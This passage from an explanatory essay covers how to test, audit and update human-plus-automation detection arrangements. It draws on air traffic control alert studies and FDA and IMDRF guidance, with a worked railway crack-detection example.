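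A person may also know the situation beyond the single case. The best field evidence comes from air traffic control, where software warns controllers when two aircraft are about to come too close or one is too low. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) compared 607 conflict alerts and 178 altitude warnings from 22 American facilities with recordings of what the controllers said and did.

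| | Conflict alerts | Altitude warnings |
|---|---|---|
| No response, en-route centres | 62% | 91% |
| No response, airports and their approaches | 44% | 61% |
| Responses that came before the alert | 67% | 68% |

None of the unanswered alerts led to an operational error, such as a loss of the required separation. Controllers were already managing the traffic, so they often dealt with the danger before the alert, which someone who only waited for alerts could not have done.

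The audit doesn't show that controllers can do without alerts. The researchers started from alerts, so their sample excluded dangers that both the software and the controller overlooked. Their percentages imply at least 375 unanswered alerts, and with no errors in that many, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.8%, which would be a lot in a system that produces alerts all day.

In the same audit, Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that 81 to 87% of the conflict alerts and 87 to 97% of the altitude warnings gave controllers no useful information, although most were correct by the software's rules. Each one interrupted someone, which can add to workload. The researchers recommended a snooze function that brings a suppressed alert back if the situation gets worse, and alerts that become more prominent as the danger approaches.

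Meyer and Kuchar also warn that an aid can add to an operator's workload. An organisation that installs one to make the job easier or to keep operators informed should check that it does so, for example by timing the work or by pausing a simulation to ask operators what is happening around them.

None of these reasons requires the person to judge every case. Staff can provide some of the insurance by viewing a random sample of the cases the aid clears and practising for breakdowns, and in that role they cannot cancel thousands of correct alarms. This does not work for wider awareness, because controllers have it only while they are doing the work.

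### Testing against the right benchmark

A test should measure the person alone, the aid alone and the two together on the same cases, then compare the pair with whichever does better alone. Many tests leave out that comparison. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) explains that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires makers of software that marks suspicious spots on medical images to show that it improves readers' performance. The railway's aid would easily pass such a test, because inspectors who make half the ideal shift reduce the total cost from 3,260 to 2,240. Nobody would notice that using the aid alone reduces it further, to 2,170. Separate FDA guidance covers tests of the software by itself, so a manufacturer may already have both results and only need to compare them.

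The railway could begin by running the aid in the background without showing people its output, which is one of the methods IMDRF recommends. This measures how well the people and the aid each perform on real cases, but not how people will use the aid.

To find that out, inspectors have to judge photographs with the aid's answers in view. They might remember photographs they have already seen, so the railway should use different inspectors or wait some weeks before showing the photographs again. If the same inspectors work both with and without the aid, half of them should begin with it and half without it. The test should match normal working conditions as closely as possible. According to FDA, readers' performance can depend on when the marks appear, what they look like, how many there are and what readers know about the targets the software can find.

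The comparison should use total cost or d′ as well as the hit rate, with separate results for important groups of cases, such as photographs taken in rain.

### How many signals a test needs

Rare signals make these comparisons expensive. Suppose one arrangement has a hit rate of 84% and another 82%, and testers try them on separate sets of cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each set needs about

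(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.84 × 0.16 + 0.82 × 0.18) / 0.02²

signals, which is about 5,500. At one signal in 200 cases, that means 1.1 million cases for each arrangement. A pilot with 50 signals can't distinguish these two arrangements, and a manager who reads its result as "no difference" may keep the worse one.

Testing both arrangements on the same signals requires far fewer signals than testing each on a separate set. Signals that both find or both miss don't show which arrangement is better, so the sample size depends on how often they disagree. If they disagree on 10% of the signals, about 2,000 signals in total are enough to distinguish a detection rate of 84% from one of 82%, compared with 11,000 for two separate sets. Using the same signals is particularly suitable for comparing an advised person with the aid alone, because the two agree most of the time.

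Larger differences take fewer signals to detect. In the rail example, the split finds 81% of the cracks and the aid alone finds 74%. Detecting that difference would take about 590 cracks for each arrangement if they were tested on separate sets, but about 290 in total in a paired test, where both are tested on the same cracks. The cracks should be spread over several inspectors, because one inspector's results are a poor guide to how others will perform.

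Collecting even 290 cracks would take 58,000 ordinary photographs. If testers add known cracks until one photograph in 20 shows one, 5,800 photographs are enough. The FDA accepts that trials under real clinical conditions may be impractical when a disease is very rare. A test with added cracks can compare values of d′ but can't predict the hit rate at work. The added cracks must resemble real ones, including the faint ones, or the test will be too easy. Adding a few cracks at a time during normal work takes longer but disturbs people's expectations less.

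### Auditing overrides

Some problems appear only after testing has ended. IMDRF warns that over-reliance on an aid may develop over time and go unnoticed in early use. It suggests that devices log their inputs and outputs, the time, the user's actions and the model version, and that manufacturers investigate when clinicians often override a device that seems to be working properly.

The bare number of overrides is already informative. For every 10,000 photographs, an inspector who used the railway's aid ideally would overrule it about 560 times, and one who made half the ideal shift would do so about 1,090 times. To judge whether the overrides help, the railway also has to know how they turned out:

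| Override (half the ideal shift) | Number | Cracks among them | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a crack where the aid was silent | 471 | 5.7 | 108 |
| Cancels an alarm | 622 | 5.9 | 23 |

Altogether the overrides save 131, which is less than the 200 it costs to have inspectors look at every photograph.

An ordinary log would not show this, because crews check the cracks that inspectors report but not the alarms they cancel. The railway would learn about the 5.7 cracks that its inspectors caught, but not the 5.9 whose alarms they cancelled. It should therefore send crews to a random sample of the cancelled alarms. If they visit 300 such places and find no crack, the railway can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its cancelled alarms are real, which is roughly the level below which cancelling is worthwhile.

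Simple counts can also mislead. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai argue in *The Complexity of Signal Detection* (2008) that controllers sometimes act without regard to an alert, or wait for more information before responding. A log that records only whether someone responded within a few seconds would count both as failures. Auditors need the time of each action and, for a sample of cases, an expert's opinion of whether it was sensible.

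Expert review can also uncover a fault in the aid. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* describes a review of all 315 conflict alerts that a West African air traffic system produced in 11 months. The experts judged 313 of them false. These false alerts occurred partly because the system did not correctly align the aircraft positions it received from different sensors, a fault that training in how to respond to alerts would not have corrected.

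### Cases that both passed

The hardest signals to audit are those that neither detector reports. With advice at half the ideal shift, the railway would pass about 8,600 photographs that neither the aid nor the inspector found suspicious, and about 7 of them would show a crack. A random sample of 1,000 of these photographs would include an average of 0.8 with a crack, so finding none would prove very little.

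The railway will learn more by checking its records whenever a crew or a later inspection finds a crack. Someone should look up the earlier photographs, see whether the crack was already visible, and record what the aid and the inspector decided. The railway can also re-examine the photographs that scored just below the aid's cutoff, where missed cracks are most concentrated, or test some stretches of track with ultrasound.

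Counting alarms is not a reliable way to notice that the aid has started missing cracks. When it works alone, the railway's aid raises about 927 alarms per 10,000 photographs, and that number commonly varies by about 30 through chance. A dirty lens that made sound rails look cracked would quickly show up in the count. But if the aid suddenly found only half as many cracks, it would raise just 19 fewer alarms, which is within the usual variation.

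### Feedback and updates

Outcomes from the audit should go back to the people who made the decisions. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 studies behind the average loss reported by Vaccaro and colleagues. A typical study had about 30 cases and no practice trials, and only 10 studies included conditions with feedback on whether answers were right. Human–AI combinations did 0.17 standard deviations worse than the better of person and AI alone without feedback and 0.12 better with it, though neither result was clearly different from zero. Explanations of the AI's answers were associated with a clear loss (0.31) when people got no feedback and a possible gain (0.30) when they did.

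No study in the set varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies may explain the pattern. Wiczorek and Meyer, whose study is outside the set, did vary it, and feedback improved results with their good aid but not with their weak one. Feedback from an audit will also be later and less complete than feedback in a laboratory. The railway has to include the cancelled alarms in the feedback, because inspectors who hear only about their successful overrides will learn to overrule the aid more often.

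Every update to the aid calls for a new comparison. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that US law lets a medical device maker get approval in advance for certain planned changes and then make them without a new submission. The plan for these changes sets performance requirements for the changed device, but a better device doesn't guarantee that the person and device will perform better together, because people also have to change how they use it.

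The railway can keep a set of test photographs that the manufacturer never sees, run each new version silently beside the old one, and then retest a group of inspectors using the new version. It should introduce the new version at a few depots first and keep the old one ready to restore. IMDRF likewise recommends phased releases and the ability to return to an earlier version.

Regulators are still working out how to monitor AI in use. In draft guidance from January 2025, quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, the FDA said manufacturers should generally have a plan for noticing and responding to changes in performance. Law (2025) reports in *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring* that the agency later asked for public comments by 1 December on which measures people use for this and how they balance expert review with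 automated monitoring.

An organisation can decide what would make it change course before it has the answers. IMDRF suggests setting thresholds in advance that prompt an investigation or a change to the model, and an organisation can do the same for the person's role. A railway that uses the advice arrangement could decide at the outset that inspectors will lose the power to cancel alarms if more than 1 in 101 of the cancelled alarms in a year's sample turn out to be real.
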